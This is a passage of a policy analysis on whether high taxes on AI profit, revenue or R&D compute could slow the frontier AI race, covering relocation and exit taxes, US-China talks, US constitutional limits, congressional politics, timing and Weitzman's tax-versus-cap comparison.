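Some billionaires left California before anyone had voted on its proposed billionaire tax. *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026) calculates that publicly confirmed departures had already removed 28.6% of the wealth the tax was meant to reach. *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall into a loss* (Lin, 2026) reports that seven people with a combined wealth of about $540 billion account for these moves, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. California has roughly 200 billionaires, so the departure of under 4% of them removed more than a quarter of the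 tax base.

The tax's designers reply that some of the seven, including Brin, had probably not cut enough ties to escape it. Jaros and Rauh expected the tax to raise about $30 billion but cost the state more than that in lost income tax. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, expected it to raise about $100 billion with only minor losses of income tax, partly because people who flee a one-time tax may come back.

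Some people facing large tax bills stayed in California. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a bill of about $8 billion and said he was staying (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Larry Page, Sergey Brin, and Peter Thiel All Fled California's Billionaire Tax*). Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the arms maker Anduril, opposed the tax but also stayed (Burleigh, 2026, *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California*).

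California voters rejected the proposed billionaire tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, as Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. They also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Because the tax will not take effect, the dispute over how many more billionaires would have left will stay unresolved.

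The episode is weaker evidence about an AI tax than the headlines suggest. Page could have avoided nearly $15 billion in tax by moving to Florida, where he spent $173 million on a compound (Lake, 2026, *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California*). But he moved his home, not Google's laboratories, and a tax on Google's profit would not have depended on where he lived. It is also harder to avoid tax by leaving the country than by leaving a state, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and taxes wealthy people who give up citizenship as if they had sold everything they own.

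### What holds frontier AI in place, and what pulls it away

The need for electricity is probably the biggest obstacle to moving data centers abroad. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and few places can supply that quickly. But electricity is scarce in the United States too. ITIF says that AI companies have already begun to look abroad for sites because of opposition from state and federal policymakers, naming Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as destinations. A cheap site with a government paying part of the cost would be attractive even without a new tax.

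The American government also controls exports of advanced AI chips, and could refuse licences to a developer moving abroad to avoid tax. It tightened its limits again just before a summit with China in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trained models are easier to move than chips because they are only large files, but officials who consider frontier models important to national security are unlikely to let an owner move one abroad. Work for the armed forces also makes it harder for developers to leave, because much of it requires security clearances.

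Staff networks would also slow a move abroad. A researcher in San Francisco can change employers without changing her children's school, and a new laboratory in the Gulf would have to offer something to make up for her losing that option.

American customers and investors give AI developers less reason to stay in the United States than one might expect. A developer can serve American customers from almost anywhere, and an American pension fund can buy shares in a foreign company. They would be a strong reason to stay only if the government restricted both foreign developers' sales to Americans and American investment in foreign companies.

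Engineers in California can train a model on chips in the Gulf, so a company can easily move its computing without moving its people. This would help it avoid a tax on American data centres, and Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead companies to shop around for low-tax locations. Moving the computing wouldn't help an American company avoid a tax on its worldwide AI profit. A foreign developer, however, could rent chips in Texas, keep its staff and profit abroad, and owe the profits tax only if the law also covered foreigners who use American computing.

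### Could a government stop companies leaving?

An exit tax treats a company that leaves as if it had sold its assets, and taxes the gain. The rate has to be as high as the tax the company is fleeing. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation fell to $316 billion in the earlier calculation of an 80% tax. In a country that taxed profit at 15%, the same future profits would be worth about $1.34 trillion. If moving cost nothing else and the whole value counted as a gain, the owners would face these choices:

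| Choice | What the owners have left |
|---|---|
| Stay and pay 80% | $316 billion |
| Leave with no exit tax | $1,345 billion |
| Leave and pay an exit tax of 21% | $1,063 billion |
| Leave and pay an exit tax of 80% | $269 billion |

Only the 80% exit tax keeps the company at home. The tax would have to be based on what the company would be worth abroad, because its share price at home would already have fallen. No developer could pay a bill of more than $1 trillion in cash, so the government would probably have to accept shares.

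An exit tax should apply from the day the government announces it, so that people can't avoid it by leaving first. The union behind Proposition 40 filed it in October 2025, and residence on 1 January 2026 decided who owed the tax, so founders had about ten weeks to leave. Even an exit tax that applies immediately covers only existing wealth, so a researcher who leaves to start a company in London owes nothing on the knowledge she takes with her.

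Taxing sales where the customers are avoids this problem, because a company would owe the same tax on those sales wherever it moved. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens that each country would collect where people use the AI, regardless of where the model runs. They would exempt business customers and want to avoid discouraging investment, so a government trying to slow the race could use little of their proposal besides the rule about location.

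A profits tax could use that rule. If half of a developer's profit came from American customers, the United States might tax that half at 80% while other countries taxed the rest at 15%. The owners would keep 52.5 cents of each dollar, whether the company was in California or Abu Dhabi. This would slow the race much less than a tax that leaves 20 cents, but no one could escape it by moving. It would also annoy voters, because a developer short of chips would rather serve a customer in Germany, where it kept 85 cents of each dollar of profit, than one in Ohio, where it kept 20.

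A blunter defence is to bar developers from the American market if they leave to avoid the tax. This would not deter a company that earns half its profit in the United States. If it left, it would lose that half and keep 85% of the rest, or 42.5 cents of each original dollar of profit, compared with 20 cents if it stayed. The threat works only if the countries making it account for more than about 76% of the company's profit. The United States may not reach that share alone, but it might with Europe, Japan and other allies.

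Kleven and colleagues explain that people's response to a tax shrinks towards zero as the area that shares the tax grows to cover the world. They thought broad coordination was unlikely in the near future, even within the European Union. Governments guard their right to set taxes, and some would gain much more from a common rate than others. If countries agreed on an AI tax, any country outside the agreement would have a very strong reason to stay out.

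### Rivals the tax cannot reach

ITIF argues that taxing AI computing would send development elsewhere without hindering it worldwide, at the expense of American leadership. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute similarly writes that any rate near 100% would dramatically shrink AI spending, and that development "would just shift offshore".

These are two separate claims, about the pace of the race and about who wins it. The contest model from earlier can keep them apart. As before, the prize is worth $90 billion in money, which a government can tax, and $10 billion in power and prestige, which it can't. Suppose three of the four companies are American and one is Chinese, and only the Americans pay a 90% tax, with no relief for their spending. Winning is then worth $19 billion to an American company ($9 billion of money after tax, plus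 the untaxed $10 billion) and the full $100 billion to the Chinese one:

| | No tax | 90% tax on all four | 90% tax on the three Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending ($ billion) | 75 | 14.3 | 17.9 |
| Chinese company's spending ($ billion) | 18.75 | 3.6 | 14.7 |
| Chinese company's chance of winning | 25% | 25% | 82% |

In this model, the race slows almost as much as it would if everyone paid the tax. The Chinese company spends less than before because it no longer has to keep up with strong rivals, but it becomes the clear favourite to win. Export controls might not prevent this. Even if chip shortages doubled the cost of every step for the company, it would have a two-in-three chance of winning the taxed race, though it would not enter the race without the tax.

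The model omits many factors, including state support, secrecy and the time a weaker company needs to catch up. It still suggests that the competitiveness objection is right about the loss of American leadership but too confident that development would continue at the same pace elsewhere. Other countries would need enough chips, power and staff to replace American development. Some supporters of a slower race would accept a loss of leadership in return for more time, but most members of Congress would not.

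The effect of a tax also depends on how much followers rely on copying. A developer can learn from its rivals' published research, or train its own model on answers from a better one. Copying is easier than discovery, so a follower may keep up its old pace for a while after the leader slows. If it is a year behind and the leader drops to half speed, it catches up after two years. It then has to make its own discoveries, and probably slows too. A tax on American developers could therefore delay the whole frontier for some time even if China ignored it, provided that Chinese progress depends on American work. The delay would be shorter if China did more original research.

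To avoid being overtaken, the US government might tax private developers and then pay them, or a national laboratory, to continue the research. Replacing everything that OpenAI and Anthropic spend would cost about $154 billion a year at third-quarter rates, but the government would need to cover only the research that investors stopped funding, and could use the tax revenue to do it.

State funding might still slow the race a little by reducing the number of competitors. In the contest model, two national programmes competing for a $100 billion prize would spend a total of $50 billion, while four companies would spend $75 billion. But a government that feared defeat could easily value victory more than any company does. If both governments valued it at $150 billion, they would together spend $75 billion, as much as the four companies. Much of that spending would probably be secret, and a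 tax on profit would not reduce it.

### Would China agree to slow down too?

A tax in both the United States and China would remove most of these problems, and the two governments discussed AI several times in 2026. The first round, in Beijing in May, ended without a signed agreement (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they held their first formal AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails and Beijing promoted its open-source AI to other countries (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

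They also planned an emergency channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Two days before the November summit in Shenzhen, officials had not publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling what the word meant, BigGo Finance reports.

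This is real progress, since a year of summits has produced a regular channel where there was none, but it is still very far from a common tax. A common tax would require each government to accept the other's definition of AI income and trust its accounts. China could also collect the tax from a developer and return the money as a subsidy. American officials would find that hard to detect, and would suspect it even if it weren't happening.

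The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries instead limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites can detect large data centres, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so each side could check much of the other's compliance without examining its financial records. The limit would still require inspections, which neither government has offered.

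An agreement among the United States and its allies looks more achievable. It could discourage relocation, because the members would control most of the rich markets and nearly all the supply of advanced chips. But it would not restrain Chinese developers, and opponents in every member country would argue first that it risked losing the race to them.

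## Could such a tax be enacted in time and kept in force?

The courts would probably uphold an 80% tax on AI profit if Congress passed one. But Congress is unlikely to do so before 2029, because President Trump can veto any bill until he leaves office that January. Some forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers before then. Even a tax passed in time would slow the race only if investors expected it to last.

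### What the US Constitution allows

The Constitution gives Congress a broad power to tax, and the Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 extends it to income from any source. Neither sets a maximum rate. ITEP's *A New Framework for Corporate Taxes* notes that the federal corporate income tax has faced little constitutional challenge. A developer contesting an 80% rate would do better to argue that it was a punishment than that Congress lacked the power to tax its income.

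That argument worked in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). Congress had imposed a 10% tax on the whole year's profit of any factory that knowingly employed a child under 14. A factory owed the same amount whether it employed one child for a day or hundreds all year, and Labor Department inspectors could help enforce the tax. The Supreme Court ruled that it was a penalty for breaking a labour rule that Congress then had no power to make. The same Revenue Act of 1918 also taxed war profits at 80%, so a high rate was not what made the child labour tax unlawful.

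In *A. Magnano Co. v. Hamilton* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Washington State tax of 15 cents a pound on margarine, although the company said the tax had ended its sales there. The judges would not strike down a tax merely because it might destroy a business. They left an exception for a tax so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscating property. In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), the Court also upheld a federal tax of $100 an ounce on some transfers of marijuana, though the tax was plainly meant to deter them.

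*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned the payment Americans owed if they went without health insurance. The Supreme Court upheld it as a tax, partly because it could never exceed the price of insurance, did not depend on anyone's intent, and was collected by the Internal Revenue Service in the usual way. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a charge could become too punitive to count as a tax, but declined to say at what point. An 80% tax on AI profit would pass most of these tests, since it would raise money and would apply whether or not a company had broken a rule, but its size would leave it most open to challenge.

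Even if the Court called the tax a penalty, Congress could also defend it under its power to regulate interstate commerce. That power now covers almost any business that crosses state lines, and in 1940 the Court upheld a 19.5% charge on coal producers who refused to join a federal price scheme. Congress could presumably limit frontier training outright, so it could also penalise companies for doing it.

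Companies might also claim that the tax took their property without compensation. Courts have rarely accepted this argument against a tax, and they enforced the wartime taxes. In 1921 La Belle Iron Works asked the Supreme Court to count its ore lands as invested capital at their estimated value of about $10 million, instead of the $190,000 it had paid for them. The Court refused, which left the company with a much smaller exemption.

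Sanders's levy on shares is more open to constitutional challenge than a tax on profit. If judges treated it as a tax on property, the Constitution would require Congress to divide the tax among the states by population, which would be impractical. A law that named OpenAI and Anthropic would also invite a challenge, because Congress may not pass laws that punish particular people or companies.

Congress can backdate a tax to some extent. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court let it close a tax loophole retroactively, reaching back about fourteen months, which cost one estate $2.5 million. Justice O'Connor warned in a separate opinion that reaching back further than the year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions. An AI tax passed in autumn could almost certainly apply from January of that year, but probably not to profits from several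 years earlier.

### France's 75% tax

French judges have been less tolerant of high rates. In 2012 President François Hollande's government passed a 75% tax on individuals' earnings above €1 million. The Constitutional Council struck it down that December because it applied to individuals, while France taxes income by household. A couple with one spouse earning €1.2 million and the other nothing would have owed the tax, but a couple earning €900,000 each would not have.

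The Council did not rule on whether 75% was too high for salaries, but in the same decision it rejected combined rates of about 75% on certain company pensions and 90.5% on anonymous savings bonds as excessive. The government then charged employers 50% on pay above €1 million, which came to roughly 75% with social contributions, and capped each company's bill at 5% of its turnover. The Council accepted this version of the tax, which raised about €420 million over two years before it expired.

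The French case concerned personal income, so it is only a loose guide to a tax on companies. But the government got its headline rate by changing who paid, and it had to accept a cap and an early end date.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will have 56 Senate seats and, by NBC's estimate, 259 House seats (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). Ending a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a Senate vote by prolonging debate, normally takes 60 senators. But tax bills can pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Republicans used it for the 2017 tax cut.

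The president could still veto a tax passed through reconciliation. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Senate Republicans and 31 House Republicans to override the veto. Such a coalition looks very unlikely for an 80% tax on a leading American industry, though Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson that coalitions of this kind no longer looked inconceivable. Many Democrats would oppose the tax too. In *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda*, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) expect moderates in the party to resist even milder tax increases.

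Such a tax has little chance of passing in the remaining weeks of the present Congress. Law360's *Tax Policy To Watch After The Midterm Elections* named changes to how the tax agency is run as candidates for a year-end package. Sponsors of the AI bills will have to reintroduce them in January. Wyden is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, and he already has draft text for his data-centre tax. The committee announced three co-sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, for the unemployment benefits bill he released the same day as the draft, but none for the tax.

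Some Republicans are open to taxing AI companies more. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Roll Call that the push to tax them was "not bad". Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has proposed a federal tax equal to 100% of any tax break that a state or local government gives a data centre (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). If Ohio waived $50 million of tax for a site, the owner would owe the federal government $50 million. The rate is confiscatory, but it applies only to the subsidy, so the company would pay the same total tax as it would have without the break.

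Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would stop data centres from deducting the cost of equipment early. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, which opposes the bill, estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. The average annual revenue would be about what OpenAI spends in two weeks. In a blog post that Thomson Reuters quotes, the three argue that taxing the resulting profits would be a better way to capture AI's gains, though they meant ordinary profit taxes rather than 80% ones.

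### Do voters want it?

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI to slow down. In October 2026, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

They also like the idea of taxing AI companies, but pollsters have asked about quite different measures:

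| Poll in 2026 | What people were asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Project 270, October | New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% of voters in battleground states |
| Working Families Power, June | Taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, to support workers | 69% of working-class voters |
| Verasight, reported in July | Making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund | 69% of 1,690 adults |

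Ramzanali cites the first two, and Stanciuc (2026) reports the third in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. None of these figures measures support for an 80% or 90% tax on profit. The Verasight poll comes closest, but people may support owning half of OpenAI without wanting to make it less profitable. Stanciuc notes that the wording of such questions can affect the answers.

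In the largest survey, reported in CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), people read short cases for and against 79 economic policies and then had to choose a side. Sixty-one policies had more supporters than opponents. Policies for jobs and training did significantly better than taxes. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing AI's gains, acknowledges that a one-sentence argument is only a first test.

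In California, Sergey Brin gave $100 million to a $300 million campaign against the 5% billionaire tax, according to Rosenberg and Rainey. Voters then rejected the tax, as Hwang reported. An 80% AI tax would give companies far more reason to spend. If AI profit were $100 billion a year, cutting the rate from 80% to 21% would save the owners $59 billion a year, and two days of those savings would pay for a $300 million campaign.

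AI companies already spend heavily on elections, though mostly to influence regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive supports a 3% tax on revenue, but that doesn't mean the company would accept an 80% tax on profit. Groups that campaign for AI taxes, such as Working Families Power, mostly want money for workers.

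### Could it arrive before the race is over?

Legislatures can move quickly once they agree. Congress passed the 2017 tax cut seven weeks after its sponsors introduced the bill, and Britain's Energy Profits Levy took about as long from announcement to law. The American oil windfall tax took a year. The table assumes that a president willing to sign an AI tax takes office in January 2029. The dates are rough judgements:

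| Step | Likely time | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and pass the law | 2 to 12 months | Spring 2029 |
| Write detailed rules on what counts as AI | 6 to 18 months | Late 2029 |
| Collect the first payments | 3 to 12 months after passage | Summer 2029 |
| Get a final ruling on whether the tax is lawful | 2 to 3 years | 2031 |
| Settle disputes over how much companies owe | 5 to 15 years | 2034 |

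A lawsuit would not necessarily delay the tax, because federal law generally bars courts from blocking collection while a tax's validity is in dispute. But a company can challenge an income tax bill in the Tax Court before paying it. A developer could declare that little of its profit came from AI, wait for an audit, and then litigate for years, as Facebook did over its Irish subsidiary.

This schedule would be too slow if the forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) are right. All of its contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, expects superhuman AI in about 2028.

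These forecasts are very uncertain. Sentinel's previous date was 2031, and before the November update even the AI Futures contributor with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of automated researchers before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Forecasts that moved this far in one revision could easily move back. If the race lasts into the mid-2030s, a tax passed in 2029 would have time to affect it, although the oil taxes that Ahlvik and colleagues studied took more than five years to have their full effect on exploration.

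An emergency could shorten the political delay. In 1940 Congress passed an excess-profits tax about three months after President Roosevelt asked for one. A serious AI accident might create similar urgency, but the government would then have quicker tools than a tax on next year's profit.

Investors can also react before a law exists. If they saw a 30% chance that a lasting 80% tax would apply by the time a developer makes its profits, they would expect to keep an average of 61 cents of each dollar instead of 79. With an elasticity of 0.5, activity would fall by about 12%. So far, investors do not seem to expect such a tax. Analysts quoted after the election still thought AI spending would stay robust in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% the next day on expectations of slower data-centre construction,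 which suggests that opinion can change fast, but Rosenberg and Rainey do not connect the fall with taxes.

### The rush before the start date

Announcing the tax in advance could speed up some training. Suppose Congress passes an 80% tax that will begin next January and lets companies deduct all their costs. A company that already pays 21% is considering a $1 billion training run that would bring in $2 billion of sales:

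| When it spends | When the sales come | Owners' gain after tax |
|---|---|---|
| This year | This year | $790 million |
| This year | Next year | −$390 million |
| Next year | Next year | $200 million |

If the tax rate on profits is due to rise from 21% to 80% in January, a company will rush to build a new model if the model can pay for itself before then. Otherwise the company will wait, because each dollar of cost will save it 80 cents of tax next year instead of 21. A few weeks' notice leaves no time to train and sell a new model, but a year's notice might leave enough.

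A developer with losses would have more reason to hurry if it could carry this year's losses into the years of the 80% tax, because $1 billion spent on training now would save it up to $800 million later. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the tax saved to 21% of the earlier losses.

Companies can change the timing of income more easily than the timing of research. Before an AI tax took effect, a developer could sell three-year subscriptions in December and book as much of the revenue as the accounting rules allowed. When Bill Clinton's election made higher taxes likely, American executives cashed in large numbers of stock options in 1992, before the increase took effect. *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (Goolsbee, 2000) found that taxable income responded strongly at first but much less after a year. The first returns under an AI tax could therefore make the industry seem to have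 shrunk when companies had only moved income to an earlier year.

Backdating the tax to the day it was announced, which would probably be lawful under *Carlton*, would remove most of these opportunities. It wouldn't stop people from acting on rumours before the announcement, and a tax that had to wait for a new president would be a campaign issue for months first.

### What if investors expect repeal?

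A tax that companies expect to end can encourage the research it was supposed to discourage. Suppose a profitable company faces an 80% tax now but expects 21% by the time its next model earns money. A $1 billion training run costs its owners $200 million after tax relief. Ignoring interest, the model has to bring in only $253 million to cover that cost, compared with $1 billion if the rate were 21% throughout. The company gains more if it can delay profit until after repeal.

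Expected repeal also protects the value of winning. The next table shows what investors would expect to keep from a prize that arrives in five years, if the 80% tax has the same chance of repeal each year and never returns:

| Chance of repeal each year | Share of the prize they expect to keep | Fall compared with a 21% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 33% | 58% |
| 20% | 60% | 24% |
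| 50% | 77% | 2% |

If the prize were two years away, a tax with a 20% chance of repeal each year would still reduce the prize's expected value by 48%. A shorter race therefore makes it less important that the tax last, but it also leaves less time to pass the law.

Investors have some reason to expect repeal, since the wartime taxes ended soon after the fighting and France's 75% tax lasted two years. But British governments have kept extending the Energy Profits Levy. A law with no end date would help a little, but one Congress can't stop a later one from changing it, and reconciliation makes a tax as easy to repeal as to pass.

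A hostile administration might be able to weaken the tax without Congress. ITEP cites a regulatory change under Trump that cut some very large corporations' taxes by $10 billion over a decade. It says it is unclear whether anyone could sue over such a change, because courts may find that nobody has suffered enough harm. With an AI tax, officials could narrow the definition of AI by regulation and leave the 80% rate unchanged. ITEP suggests writing tax laws so that a fall in revenue clearly harms some party, which could then sue the government.

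Spending the revenue on popular programmes could also protect the tax. Casar's bill would put its proceeds into a trust fund for jobs in areas such as childcare and construction, and the people in those jobs would have a reason to defend the tax. But if the tax shrank AI profit and the fund ran short, they might ask for a lower rate that would raise more revenue.

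## Would a different tax, or a cap, slow the race better?

A tax on R&D compute would probably slow frontier development more reliably than a near-confiscatory tax on profit. Developers would owe the tax as soon as they ran an experiment, even if they never made any money, and buying more compute would raise their tax bill instead of lowering it as it would under a profit tax. A cap would control the amount of research more tightly, but officials could easily set it at the wrong level. Under either policy, officials would have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

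### What developers would do the next day

| Tax on | A developer's first response | What would fall most |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Buy more deductible compute and book profit elsewhere | Fundraising by developers that need investors |
| Revenue | Raise prices and move spare chips from customers to research | Ordinary use |
| Shares | Put off selling new shares and borrow instead | Fundraising |
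| Tokens sold | Shorten answers and sell finished work instead of tokens | Ordinary use |
| Compute in large training runs | Train smaller models and run more experiments | The largest training runs |
| All R&D compute | Cancel the least promising experiments and try to pass others off as customer service | Frontier research |

Imagine a developer that breaks even on $40 billion of sales a year. It spends $15 billion on compute for customers, $20 billion on R&D compute and $5 billion on everything else. A profits tax would collect nothing from it, however high the rate. A 10% revenue tax would collect $4 billion if the developer changed nothing. That tax would reduce what the developer keeps from another $1 billion of sales to $900 million, without changing the cost of experiments. Research would therefore become more attractive compared with serving customers, at least until the lost revenue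 forced the developer to cut back.

A 20% tax on R&D compute would also collect $4 billion but have the opposite effect. It would raise the cost of another $1 billion of experiments to $1.2 billion, while the developer would keep all the revenue from extra sales.

A tax on tokens sold works much like a revenue tax. Calero (2026) objects in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that dangers such as losing control of AI come mostly from more capable models, not from wider use of existing ones. A token tax would still slow research indirectly, because customers' money helps pay for that research. Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax partly because they think it poses little risk to innovation, and they rate a tax on computing operations as a high risk. A government that wants to slow frontier development therefore has a reason to prefer the tax on operations.

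Taxing only the final training runs would leave most research untaxed. Calero puts these runs at about 10% of R&D compute, though the figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. In the example, the runs cost $2 billion, so the tax would need a 200% rate to collect $4 billion. The developer could train a smaller model and spend the money on experiments, which would continue to produce better algorithms.

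An older idea is to tax the data that a model learns from. In one version, the tax depends on the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. A rate that came to $1 billion for a language model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would come to 73 cents for a small model that detects skin cancer. Data multiplied by parameters is also a rough measure of the computing that training requires, so this is close to a tax on training runs. Critics argued that the first company to reach a new level of capability creates most of the danger and that imitators add little, so the tax should depend on how a model compares with the best existing one.

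The R&D tax would have to be high to matter. A tax that doubled the cost of research would roughly halve the amount done, by Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen's long-run estimate. That is about the same effect as an 80% profits tax with limited relief and an elasticity of 0.5. By their short-run estimate, research would fall by only about 7% at first. Progress would also slow by less than research spending fell. If quadrupling R&D compute only doubles the pace of progress, as Gan assumes, then halving compute would make a year's progress take about 17 months.

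### Calero's three limits

Calero thinks a slowdown is most useful during what he calls a critical window, when AI is close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study the danger properly but has not reached it yet. A six-month pause well before the window would delay its start by six months without making it longer.

An early pause could even shorten the window. While large training runs are paused, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better algorithms. This unused progress is called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use it all at once, so capabilities rise faster than they would have without the pause. A large overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce, because more companies and countries can afford to break it and each would gain more by doing so.

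Calero therefore wants capabilities to keep rising, but slowly, under three limits:

- a tax on each company's R&D compute that starts above a threshold and rises with use
- a hard cap above the taxed range on the R&D compute a company can use in a year
- a separate cap on the compute in any single training run.

The tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt, while the hard cap is for dangers that may appear suddenly. Single runs need a cap because limits on research take years to have their full effect, and one enormous run could raise capabilities immediately. A large run is also harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. Companies could earn a higher research cap by showing regulators that they can manage faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety.

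Calero does not suggest rates, so the figures in this example are invented. A company might use $10 billion of R&D compute a year tax-free, pay 50% on the next $10 billion and 200% on the $10 billion after that, and be barred from using more than $30 billion. At the cap it would owe $25 billion. If it split into two companies that used $15 billion each, they would owe only $5 billion in total, and their combined cap would be $60 billion. Calero acknowledges this problem and says officials would need a way to count related companies together.

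He also worries that research compute would be hard to measure, because it is spread across many experiments and a company could report some of it as serving customers. Officials could make a rough check by subtracting customer use from the company's total. Irwin and colleagues note that cloud companies' records show whether clients are training models or running them, which would help with rented chips.

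Some uses of computing are hard to classify even when the company is honest. A developer might use the same model to write training data for the next model and to do the company's accounts. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and whose results help its research.

Another weakness of caps on each company is that they restrict only the leaders. Their rivals could catch up, and ideas would still spread between companies, so Calero thinks the whole field might need a limit too.

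### Fixing the cost or fixing the amount

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* gave economists their standard way of choosing between a tax and a cap. If officials knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, either could produce the same result. The choice matters because officials will probably misjudge that value.

In the table below, compute costs $20 million a unit, and each additional unit is worth $1 million less to the developer than the last. Officials expect the first unit to be worth $100 million, so they expect the developer to use 80 units. They want to halve that with either a tax of $40 million a unit or a cap of 40 units.

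| What the first unit is really worth | Units used with no limit | Units used with the tax | Units used with the cap | What one more unit would gain the developer under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 40 | 0 | 40 | Nothing |
| $100 million | 80 | 40 | 40 | $40 million |
| $140 million | 120 | 80 | 40 | $80 million |

The tax sets the extra cost of each unit of research, but the amount of research that results is uncertain. It could fall to zero or be as high as officials had originally expected without a tax. With the cap, officials know the maximum amount of research but not what the limit will cost.

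Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the harm rises. Rewritten for this example, Weitzman's formula is:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(c − h)/(2c²)

Here c is how fast the value of another unit falls as the developer uses more, h is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² measures how uncertain officials are about what compute is worth. In the table, c is $1 million per unit, and σ² is about 1,067 if the three rows are equally likely. With those values, the cap is better by about $1.1 billion when h is $3 million per unit, and the tax is better by about $270 million when h is $0.5 million.

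Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight might attract too few aircraft, which would be a disaster, so it is safer to order the number needed, even if that costs more than it should. If AI becomes dangerous abruptly at some level of capability, a cap is better than a tax for the same reason.

Two more parts of Weitzman's analysis favour a cap on AI research. Taxes work best when there are many producers with different costs, because those that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they use similar technology. Taxes also do worse when cutting back is most expensive for producers at the times it is most valuable. That seems likely in an AI race, since a developer close to a breakthrough would pay the most to continue, and its next step might also be the most dangerous.

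Climate policy is the main counterexample. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer found that a price on greenhouse gases brings several times the net benefit of a cap. Gases build up over decades, so a year of unexpectedly high emissions adds little to the damage. R&D compute may be similar while dangerous AI is still distant, because one year's experiments add little to what researchers already know. This would support starting with a tax and adding a cap as the danger approaches, though officials may not know when the danger is close.

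Carbon markets combine the two by letting companies trade allowances under a fixed total. Calero doubts that this would suit AI, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, while an operation at a frontier developer is more dangerous than one at a start-up. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a market, but mainly to save energy and help smaller companies compete. According to the paper, carbon markets usually give out free allowances in proportion to a company's output. An AI market that copied this rule would give a growing developer more allowances every year.

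### Why a fixed tax weakens

A tax set in dollars has less effect as computing gets cheaper and the expected rewards grow. Consider a training run that costs $1 billion today and should earn $2 billion. If the cost falls by 30% a year and the reward rises by 50% a year, the tax needed to stop the run rises quickly:

| Year | Cost of the run | Expected reward | Tax needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
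| Now | $1.00 billion | $2.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 1 | $0.70 billion | $3.00 billion | $2.30 billion |
| 2 | $0.49 billion | $4.50 billion | $4.01 billion |
| 3 | $0.34 billion | $6.75 billion | $6.41 billion |

A $2 billion tax would stop the run today, but a year later the developer would pay it and still make $300 million. To keep stopping the run, a percentage tax would have to rise even faster, from 100% of the cost now to nearly 1,900% in the third year.

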